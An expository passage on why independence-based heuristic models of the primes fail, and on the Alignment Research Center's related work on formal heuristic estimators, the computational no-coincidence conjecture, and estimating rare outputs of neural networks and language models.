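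One can also test the prediction by fixing the degree of g and letting the field grow. Alexei Entin proved the prediction for separable polynomials in this limit, and *Explicit Error Term in the Chebotarev Density Theorem for Function Fields* (Benbenishty Shpilka, 2026) gives explicit bounds on the error. These bounds also cover fields with a prime number of elements, which Sawin and Shusterman's theorem does not.

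### Could this happen over the integers?

A similar failure over the integers would require a polynomial whose values have an odd number of prime factors much more or less often than an even number, for reasons unrelated to small divisors. The main reason to doubt that one exists is that the mechanism depends on the characteristic. Over a finite field of characteristic p, the derivative of T^p is zero, but no nonconstant polynomial with integer coefficients has derivative zero. Sawin and Shusterman note that the affected family has no counterpart over the integers. An integer also has no roots to permute, and nobody knows a counterpart to the discriminant formula that gives μ(n) without factoring n.

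Numerical evidence also supports the usual conjecture. Conrad averaged μ(n³ + 2n + 1) over n up to a million and got 0.00028, while random signs would typically give an average of up to about 0.001. Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured in 1965 that such averages tend to zero for every polynomial without repeated factors, but mathematicians have proved this only for degree 1.

More is known about typical polynomials. In *The distribution of prime values of random polynomials*, Kravitz, Woo and Xu (2025) choose the coefficients at random from a range that grows almost exponentially with the largest input X. They prove that almost all such polynomials take about as many prime values as Bateman and Horn predicted. They also study the Liouville function, which is 1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if it has an odd number. The sum of this function over the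 first X values of a random polynomial, divided by √X, has the same limiting normal distribution as a sum of coin tosses scaled the same way. Browning, Sofos and Teräväinen (2022), in *Bateman-Horn, polynomial Chowla and the Hasse principle with probability 1*, had already proved the Bateman–Horn prediction for almost all polynomials with much smaller coefficients, bounded by a power of X.

Kravitz and colleagues call their results "weak evidence" for the original conjectures. A theorem about almost all polynomials could easily hold despite an example like Swan's, since polynomials in T^p also make up a vanishing proportion of all polynomials over a finite field. Their method still works when all but two of the coefficients are fixed, so exceptions would have to be rare even among polynomials of the form ax^8 + b. But it cannot rule out an exception for any particular a and b.

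Sieve methods cannot settle the question because they have difficulty distinguishing numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number, a limitation known as the parity barrier. Iwaniec proved that n² + 1 is a product of at most two primes for at least a constant times X/log X of the integers n between X and 2X. His theorem does not rule out that n² + 1 is a product of exactly two primes in all those cases. The counts up to a billion show no sign of this, but nobody has proved that n² + 1 is prime for infinitely many n.

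## How a heuristic estimate can notice and correct hidden structure

Mathematicians had the tools to find several of these hidden dependences decades before they found them. An algorithm that makes heuristic estimates would need definite rules for when to presume independence and when to stop presuming it. In a 2012 blog post about the ABC conjecture, Terence Tao stated two informal rules. His basic heuristic is to expect events to behave independently if there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. His advanced heuristic is to treat events with an obvious correlation as independent after conditioning on its cause, if we suspect no further correlation.

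Cramér's model applies the basic heuristic to all integers. The advanced heuristic leads to the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture by first accounting for divisibility by small primes. But the words "obvious" and "suspect" in these heuristics refer to what a particular person has noticed, so an algorithm can't follow either one. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, asked whether a formal definition could replace this judgement.

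### Heuristic estimators

The heuristic estimator that Christiano and colleagues define takes an expression X and a set of arguments about it, and returns a number Ẽ(X), its best guess for X given those arguments. If X is 1 when some statement is true and 0 when it is false, Ẽ(X) serves as the statement's probability. The estimator returns a default guess even when it has no arguments, whereas a proof verifier leaves a statement undecided unless it is given a valid proof. A single proof settles a question for good, but a new heuristic argument can overturn an earlier one, so the estimator accepts several arguments at once.

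Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant c is c.
- Estimates are linear, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = a·Ẽ(X) + b·Ẽ(Y).
- Any proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments are present.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
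- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)·Ẽ(Y).

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" precisely. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they don't claim that having all six would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

Simple estimators quickly give inconsistent answers. For example, suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds for a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

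### A circuit with three inputs

Boolean circuits are a simple setting for testing estimators. A circuit combines input bits through gates such as AND, OR and XOR. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when the input bits are random.

The example in the 2022 paper has three input bits, and its output is the XOR of two AND gates. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, each AND gate equals 1 with probability 3/8. The estimate for the output is then

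(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64.

The true value is 2/8, or 16/64, because only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce a 1. The two AND gates share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates would.

We can reproduce these numbers with input bits z₁, z₂ and z₃ and a gate s = z₁ XOR z₃. One AND gate combines s with (z₁ OR z₂), and the other combines s with (z₂ OR z₃). The estimates below correct for one dependence at a time, and each row includes the corrections above it.

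| Dependence taken into account | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 30/64 |
| Both AND gates use s | 12/64 |
| Both OR gates use z₂ | 8/64 |
| s = 1 only when z₁ and z₃ differ | 16/64 |

For example, the output is always 0 when s = 0. When s = 1, it is the XOR of the two OR gates, each of which equals 1 with probability 3/4. Treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 2·(3/4)·(1/4) = 3/8 that they differ, and halving this because s = 1 half the time gives 12/64. Every correction in the table is valid, but the one for z₂ moves the estimate away from the true value, and the estimate is correct only after all three have been made.

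Christiano and colleagues built an estimator that can track whichever correlations are specified in an argument. They consider it inadequate because it often gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

Combining two arguments is also difficult. One of their examples is to estimate the total weight of all the closed routes that visit every vertex of a network once, where a route's weight is the product of its edge weights. One argument uses the condition that exactly one edge of the route leaves each vertex, and another uses the condition that exactly one enters it. Multiplying the two corrections, which again presumes independence, gives a better estimate than either correction alone for many networks, but a worse estimate than no correction for networks with a few very heavy edges. This happens because choosing the same edge twice violates both conditions, and heavy edges make such repeats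 common. Accounting for repeated edges usually fixes the estimate. The corrections for different small primes don't have this problem because they are independent.

### Which checks would have exposed the failures

The failures of the prime models can serve as test cases for an estimator. For each failure, the next table lists a check that exposes it. The dates under "Means available" show when the heuristic calculation became possible, which was often long before a proof was.

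| Failed prediction | Check that exposes the failure | Means available | Failure noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin primes and other patterns | Condition on divisibility by small primes | 1923 | Before the model |
| Last digits of consecutive primes | Work out what the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies for consecutive primes | 1923 | Counts in 2002, explanation in 2016 |
| Primes in short intervals | Work out what a model restricted to quasi-primes implies | 1937 | 1985 |
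| Primes in progressions with large differences | Do the same calculation for progressions | 1937 | 1989 |
| Constant for the largest gap | Do the same calculation for gaps | 1937 | 1995 |
| Typical error in the count of primes | Compare the model's variance with Cramér's theorem | 1920 | A few years after 1985, published in 2007 |
| Irreducible values of polynomials over finite fields | Find an exact formula for the parity of the number of factors | 1878 and 1897 | About 40 years after Swan's example of 1962 |

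Conditioning on small divisors is almost mechanical. An algorithm can go through the primes in order and stop when the correction factors are close enough to 1.

Working out the consequences of a corrected model takes more initiative. Pintz, following Granville, describes how someone could have reached Maier's result much earlier. Cramér's random set contains even "primes", which suggests choosing only among quasi-primes, so the corrected model could have appeared right after the original. Anyone rechecking Cramér's conjecture about gaps with it would have needed to count quasi-primes in intervals whose length is a power of log x. Buchstab published the irregularities in these counts in 1937.

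The remaining step would have been to show that the primes follow the distribution of the quasi-primes. Pintz calls this hopeless for any single interval. But primes should be denser among quasi-primes by exactly the same factor as in the coprime columns of Maier's matrix. This match suggests averaging over many intervals, as Maier did.

This route is easier to see in hindsight, and nobody took it for 48 years, although the necessary facts about small primes were known throughout. An estimator that already conditioned on small primes would have given the right answer for an interval just after a multiple of all those primes, but someone would have had to ask about such an interval.

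A theorem can show that a prediction is wrong without showing which events are dependent. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, Cramér's 1920 theorem shows that his model's variance for the count of primes is too large by a factor of at least about log x. An estimator that is linear and respects proofs would have to include covariances between different integers that cancel nearly all of the excess. Since there are about x² ordered pairs of integers up to x, an average correlation of about −1/x is enough. No test of two particular integers near 10^18 could reveal a correlation that small, and Tao's basic heuristic, which accounts only for strong correlations, would omit it.

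An exact identity can change an estimate completely. Consider the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If we treat sums of two cubes and cubes as independent sets, we expect about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000, and infinitely many in all. A search up to a million finds none. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of this at about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive. However, if we write A = a³ and B = b³, then the cubes of

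A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³ and −A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³

add up to the cube of 3abc(A² + AB + B²). One solution therefore produces infinitely many others, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. The discriminant formula has the same effect on Swan's example, where it reduces the expected number of irreducible values in degree 16 from 512 to 0.

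A failed search for solutions is weak evidence that such an identity exists. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The independent estimate predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988 by showing that there are infinitely many solutions. The smallest has d = 422,481.

### Restricting the model to global questions

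An estimator might avoid these problems by using Cramér's model only for questions where it works well. Christiano and colleagues, citing Pintz, remark that people usually consider the model applicable only to "global" questions, and they hope to replace this informal judgement with a formal one. But Pintz describes the informal judgement as the general belief before 1985, and his paper contains a counterexample to it.

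He calls the distribution of primes in long intervals global and their distribution in short intervals "semi-global". Maier's theorem refutes the model on a semi-global question. The model also fails on a question as global as any about primes, since it gets the typical size of the error in the count of primes from 0 to x wrong, and not just for rare values of x.

Knowing that a question is global therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model's prediction is right. For the same count up to x, the model predicts correctly, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, that the error stays below x^(1/2+ε), but it is wrong that the error is typically about √(x·log x). The neglected correlations reduce the typical error by a factor of √(log x), which doesn't affect the weaker prediction because x^ε grows faster than any power of log x. Neglected correlations matter only when they are large compared with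 the precision of the question, and an estimator can judge this only if it has some estimate of them.

### Conditioning on a true property

We can correct Cramér's model by conditioning on a true property of the primes, such as the fact that no prime is a multiple of a smaller prime. But Christiano and colleagues point out that if we may condition the random set on any true property of the primes, we can reach arbitrary conclusions.

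A contrived example shows how. Among the million integers after 10^100, Cramér's model predicts about 19 pairs n and n + 2, and the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts 25 twin prime pairs. The chance that the random set has no such pairs in this range is about 6 × 10^(−9). We now condition the random set on agreeing with the primes up to 1,000 or having no such pairs in this range.

The primes have this property because they agree with themselves up to 1,000. The probability that a random set agrees with them that far is below 10^(−150), so almost every random set with the property has it because it contains no twin pairs in the range. Conditioning the model on the property therefore makes it practically certain that there are no twin primes in the range. If we replace "no pairs" with "at least 100 pairs" in the property, it becomes practically certain that there are at least 100.

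The trick is easy to spot here because the property refers to the conclusion. A formal estimator would need a general rule that excludes such properties but still allows conditioning on divisibility, and nobody has found one.

One can also condition on so much that nothing remains to be estimated. If the only candidates in the random model are the primes themselves, as in the limiting case of Pintz's theorem, the model reproduces every statistic of the primes without explaining any of them. Similarly, one can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by checking every input, but this replaces one surprising fact with a long list of apparent coincidences. Christiano and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the length of the explanation. They consider this formula too crude because some steps of an argument are more surprising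 than others.

### Corrections that make an estimate worse

As in the circuit, a valid correction can increase the error of an estimate about primes. Cramér's model predicts 24% too few twin primes. Correcting only for the fact that n and n + 2 are both even or both odd doubles the prediction, which makes it 51% too high. Adding the correction for the prime 3 reduces the excess to 14%, and the corrections for larger primes remove the rest.

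Taking a new proof into account can make any estimator's result less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate each as 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate of A + B + C from 0 to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the original estimate was closer.

Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this. The correction for each odd prime lowers the estimated number of twin primes. Presenting all of these corrections but omitting the one for 2 would give half the accepted value without any false statement.

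Adding the missing argument solves the problem in this case. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a requirement that every well-supported estimate have some argument that, once included, keeps it close to the accepted value, even if an opponent chooses all the other arguments. For twin primes, this argument would be a formal version of the Hardy–Littlewood calculation. An estimator could pass any fixed list of such tests by having the answers built in, so they propose keeping some examples secret. However, for some statements that refer to the estimator itself, they expect new arguments to push the estimate up and down forever.

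### What a stated probability leaves out

A heuristic estimate can be wrong by chance or because of a dependence that nobody has noticed. For example, if we treat the primality of different numbers as independent, we expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be surprising. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for unnoticed dependence. This is why Cramér's model can give probability 1 to the false statement that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring integers are both prime.

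Their estimates for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ show how a probability changes as arguments accumulate.

| Argument added | Probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 and b ≤ a | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers are denser among smaller numbers | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

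These corrections are small and partly cancel, and the original conclusion that there is probably no solution was right. For cubes, one identity changed the probability of a solution from 100% to 0%. The 100% estimate was much more vulnerable to new arguments than the 2.8% estimate, even though it seemed more certain.

Past experience might indicate how often heuristic arguments overlook something important. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They attributed about 30% to Cramér's model. But they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing, and they warn against taking the figures too seriously. Because the problems are unsolved, the survey measures how often such arguments are available, not how often they are right.

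### Predictable errors

Overlooked structure can show up as a pattern in an estimator's errors. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected for any it could predict.

Their example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the next is 4 brings it back to 90. When all twenty digits are known, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. Before seeing any of these proofs, we should expect the estimate after the first one to be 90 on average.

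They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The *iterated estimation* property requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. So the estimate from a few arguments should equal the best guess, from those same arguments, of what the estimate would be with more. A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π))·G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

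whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. This means that an estimate of some other quantity X, made from arguments the estimator has already used, should not help to predict the error in its estimate of Y. Conditional expectations in probability theory obey similar laws.

Both properties require the estimator to estimate its own output, so an algorithm could recognize expressions of this form and return the required answer as a special case, without being any better at estimating other quantities. The properties also give little guidance on how an estimator should handle simple inputs, because even the simplest condition contains the estimator's own code.

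Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered errors over a collection of similar problems. If Y is drawn at random from the collection and f(Y) is the estimate, then f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0.

This holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to the estimates cannot reduce their mean squared error. When X = 1, the condition is only that the errors average to zero.

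Cramér's model shows why the choice of predictors matters. Suppose we choose a distance d at random between 1 and some large h, and let Y be the number of prime pairs at distance d, divided by the model's prediction. The model's estimate of Y is always 1. If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds, Gallagher's theorem implies that Y averages about 1, so the model passes the test with X = 1. But the error is about −1 at every odd distance and averages about 1 at even distances. If X is instead 1 for even d and 0 for odd d, the average of (Y − 1)·X is about 1/2 rather than 0, because the parity of d predicts the direction of every error. Detecting Maier's irregularities would require a predictor that indicates whether an interval begins just after a multiple of all the small primes.

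Even when the predictors are given, an accurate estimate can be hard to compute. Christiano and colleagues proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for the expected product of several dependent normal variables is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They also studied the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but has no minus signs. Linear regression on three predictors gives an accurate estimator, but its estimate is sometimes negative for a matrix with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator from the same predictors avoids this mistake but isn't accurate. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed and left open whether some other formal version of the principle would.

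### The no-coincidence principle

Looking for hidden structure after a surprising failure makes sense only if there is likely to be some. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there should be an explanation, although not necessarily a proof. Chebyshev's bias fits the principle, because it looked like a coincidence but the squares of primes explain it. The proofs still depend on unproved hypotheses about zeros.

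Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a precise conjecture in this spirit. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits in such a way that different inputs always give different outputs. The supposed coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so the chance that none does is about

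(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, this is about 10^(−445). Some circuits do have property P, such as the one that flips every bit, but that one has it for an obvious reason.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm V can recognize such reasons when given a circuit and a string of advice. Every circuit with property P must have advice of polynomial length that makes V accept. For 99% of random circuits, there must be no advice that makes V accept.

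V can accept a circuit without proving that it has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Then only 2^n cases matter, and the chance that none of them ends in n zeros is about 1/e. That makes P plausible, so V should accept the circuit even if P turns out to be false. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of nearly all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists think that is false.

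An earlier version used circuits that output 1 for every input. It failed as a test of explanation because V could try a few random inputs and accept if the output was always 1. Sampling can give strong evidence that a pattern exists without explaining it. In the final version, finding a counterexample to P by sampling may be infeasible.

### Replies and later work

In the discussion under *A computational no coincidence principle*, one reader argued that the general principle is almost certainly false. Some patterns hold over an enormous range before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so it would be strange if the two never occurred together. The post's defenders answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. The reader replied that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have its own limits, and that most facts about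 arbitrary computations have no explanation shorter than the computation itself.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that the principle does not cover ordinary coincidences. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, about ten of them should happen for no particular reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is much too unlikely to be explained by the number of alternatives. Property P is so unlikely that one would not expect any circuit to have it by chance.

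This is a good answer to the point about arbitrary computations, but it doesn't show that the reason for a very unlikely fact must be short. If some circuits had property P only for reasons of exponential length, the conjecture could be false. The experimental evidence is limited to small circuits, where the structure responsible for P was obvious. A defender in the discussion acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The Alignment Research Center expects that, even if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P purely by chance.

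Another reader noticed that the conjecture would be trivially true if the random circuits were made only of Toffoli gates, a common type of reversible gate. Such circuits always leave a string of zeros unchanged, so none of them has property P. The post avoids this problem by allowing every reversible gate on three bits.

Researchers have proved a similar statement in an easier setting. A random network with three groups of n vertices, in which each possible edge between groups is present with a probability of order n^(−1/2), typically contains about n^1.5 triangles. If a network has more than about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, a verifier given suitable advice can recognize the excess in time proportional to the number of edges, and the verifier almost never accepts a random network. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. The Alignment Research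 Center moved on to circuits because these settings were too simple to produce an interesting principle.

Opinions outside the organization also differ. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that a plausible further assumption would strengthen the conjecture. According to *refuting NCP*, a set of critical notes on earlier versions, such principles probably hold for many systems that can be compressed, but not in general.

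More recent work compares heuristic estimates with sampling. *Low probability estimation* describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the quantity's structure can do at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports such an algorithm for one class of neural networks with random weights.

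Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with the Liouville function λ(n), whose values are 1 and −1. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to 2^30 and have calculated m values, which sum to s. Sampling assumes the other values resemble the calculated ones, so it gives an estimate of s/m. The alternative is to presume the other values average zero and are independent of the calculated ones, which gives s/2^30.

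This presumption is slightly wrong. The sum of λ(d) over all divisors d of n is 1 if n is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. If the Riemann hypothesis holds and no zero is repeated, this identity leads to a small bias: the sum of λ(n) up to x, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about −0.68√x instead of 0. At 2^30, that is about −22,400. The post's author expects that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a better one will explain the failure, as it does here. But he writes that the organization does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of identifying such structure and using it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

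## Independence assumptions in explanations of neural networks

The weights of a neural network determine its output for every input, but there are usually far too many inputs to check. Researchers normally estimate how often a network produces a certain output by running it on a random sample. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate this frequency from the weights instead, partly because the rarest outputs almost never appear in a sample. Its estimates rely on heuristic explanations, which treat quantities inside the network as independent apart from the dependences they include. Number theorists correct Cramér's model in much the same way, by adding dependences it leaves out, and in both cases an overlooked dependence can make an estimate wrong.

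### Carrying an estimate through the layers

Each layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed activation function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If the inputs are random, every value in the network is a random variable, and the task is to estimate the mean of the output.

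Christiano and colleagues describe three methods for circuits made of additions and multiplications. The simplest, mean propagation, tracks only an estimated mean for each value. Sums cause no error, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. For a product, the method multiplies the two means, which is right only if the factors are uncorrelated. It therefore estimates the mean of X² as 0 when X is standard normal, although the true mean is 1.

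Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. It can then compute the mean of a product exactly, as the product of the means plus the covariance. But the next step may require the covariance between this product and a third value, which pairwise covariances don't determine. To compute it, the method assumes that the values are jointly normal. The normal distribution has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, so in this sense it adds the least further structure.

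Cumulant propagation extends covariance propagation to larger groups of values. The joint cumulant of a group measures the part of the relationship among its values that smaller groups do not account for. We define cumulants so that the mean of a product equals a sum over every way of dividing its factors into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. For three variables with mean 0, the third cumulant is the mean of their product. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for jointly normal variables, so covariance propagation is cumulant propagation stopped at order 2. Stopping at order K assumes that no more than K values interact at once.

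The next table shows the effect of dropping higher-order cumulants when X is standard normal and Y = X² − 1, which also has mean 0. Each row uses the exact cumulants up to some order and sets the rest to zero.

| Cumulants used | Presumption | Mean of X² | Mean of X²Y | Mean of X²Y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | No correlations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to order 2 | Jointly normal values | 1 | 0 | 2 |
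| Up to order 3 | No interactions of four or more factors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Up to order 4 | No interactions of five or more factors | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The last row is exact, because a product of four factors involves no cumulants beyond the fourth.

Tracking every cumulant soon takes a lot of computation. A layer of 256 values has nearly 17 million third-order cumulants, although many are equal by symmetry. The estimator that Christiano and colleagues found inadequate saves work by setting to zero every cumulant that does not appear in any argument, and this can produce impossible values. In one of their examples, X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to zero gives (X − 2Y + Z)² a mean of −1.2, although a square cannot be negative.

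A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the mean of the square to 0.42. Here we presume that X and Z are independent once we know Y, as in Tao's advanced heuristic. Christiano and colleagues can calculate such guesses quickly when the known covariances form a chain or a tree, but they know of no general method for higher cumulants.

### Two neurons that are never both positive

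Let X be standard normal again, and suppose one neuron has the value ReLU(X) and another has the value ReLU(−X). Each is positive half the time and has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. They are never both positive, so their product is always 0. If we assumed they were independent, we would predict that both are positive a quarter of the time and that their product has mean 1/(2π), or about 0.159.

If the next layer adds the two values, the sum is the absolute value of X. Assuming independence gives the correct mean of 0.798 but a variance of 0.682 instead of 0.363. This error affects the mean at the next nonlinear step. For example, the square of the sum has mean 1, but the mean calculated under independence is 1.318.

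Covariance propagation can correct this. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* uses a formula for the covariance of two neurons after an activation function, which expands the function in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to the normal distribution. For ReLU applied to two jointly normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, it gives

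c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + ….

Here c = −1, and the full series sums to −1/(2π), which exactly cancels the estimate of 0.159 that assumes independence. If we keep only the first term, the estimated mean of the product is −0.091, which is impossible for a product that is never negative. Keeping the first three terms gives −0.005.

In a wide network with random weights, two different neurons in a layer of n neurons typically have a covariance of order 1/√n, so the later terms are negligible. But a trained network can have neurons that are exact opposites.

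### Right on average and wrong on rare inputs

The variable Y = X² − 1 is determined by X, but the two are uncorrelated because their product has mean 0. Assuming independence therefore gives the right mean for XY and the right variance for X + Y, which is 3.

The dependence matters when both values are large. X exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Y exceeds 8 exactly when X is above 3 or below −3, which has probability 0.0027. If these events were independent, both would happen with probability about 3.6 × 10^(−6). But Y always exceeds 8 when X exceeds 3, so the true probability is 0.00135, about 370 times the independent estimate.

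Covariance propagation is even less accurate here because it also assumes that Y is normal. A normal variable with Y's variance of 2 would exceed 8 with probability 7.7 × 10^(−9), so the estimated probability of both events is about 10^(−11). The third cumulant of X, X and Y is 2, so tracking third-order cumulants reveals the dependence. But a limited list of cumulants does not determine how often extreme values occur. Similarly, Gallagher's average does not show the irregular intervals that Maier found.

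Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows why researchers would still want to assume independence when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a program called a catastrophe detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10^(−18). Estimating that probability directly by sampling would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

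Now suppose that all three conditions hold in 1% of the cases where the first one does. The true probability is then 10^(−8), ten billion times the estimate, and three million samples would probably include no case where all three hold. The estimate is only as reliable as the evidence for independence, which has to come from analyzing the network.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model assigns a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests several methods for estimating the probability that a small language model gives a particular token the highest score when the input comes from a specified distribution, such as random English or Spanish text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting and considers probabilities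 between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), which are too small to estimate practically by ordinary sampling.

Two of the methods extrapolated from the network's internal values on ordinary inputs. The first fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The second split each recorded set of internal values into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. It could then combine any first part with any second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones.

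The other two methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for favouring those inputs. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) over eight input distributions for two of the models.

| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation from a normal distribution | 5.77 | 6.12 |
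| Recombining parts presumed independent | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling guided by gradients | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling by a random walk through inputs | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Presuming independence between the two parts worked much better than fitting a normal distribution, but searching for relevant inputs worked better still. The ranking varied with the kind of input. In the first model, for example, recombination had a loss of 2.97 on Spanish text, compared with 4.26 for the random walk.

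The 2026 follow-up introduces another estimator, which works with the internal values just before the model calculates its scores. A rare output corresponds to a simple condition on these values, that one score exceeds all the others. According to *Low probability estimation*, the Alignment Research Center instead turned after 2024 to simpler networks with random weights, where it could analyse the methods mathematically.

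### Beating sampling on random networks

The May 2026 paper on wide random MLPs reports the clearest success so far. It considers networks whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and estimates each network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The algorithm uses the network's weights but runs no inputs through it. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and updates them at every layer.

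For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the authors proved that their algorithm can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the width. Their analysis indicates that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. This works because random weights keep high-order interactions among many different neurons small, so ignoring them adds little error.

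Even in a network with random weights, some dependences are too strong to leave out. Interactions in which the same neuron appears more than once are an example, because a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The algorithm therefore calculates these terms separately, using powers of each neuron's value. When this and a related correction were removed, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm did worse than sampling.

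The authors tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the error was about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, tracking fourth-order cumulants was worse than sampling. The authors conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, so a deeper network would have to be wider for the estimates to be as accurate.

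They also tested rare events by replacing the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, and the algorithm tracked cumulants up to order 3. It used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would contain one event of probability 1/5,695 on average. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, its relative error was still below 30%, and it outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

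This is encouraging, because a method can get averages right and rare events badly wrong, as the X and Y example shows. But the networks were random, so there was no reason to expect unusually strong dependence among their extreme values.

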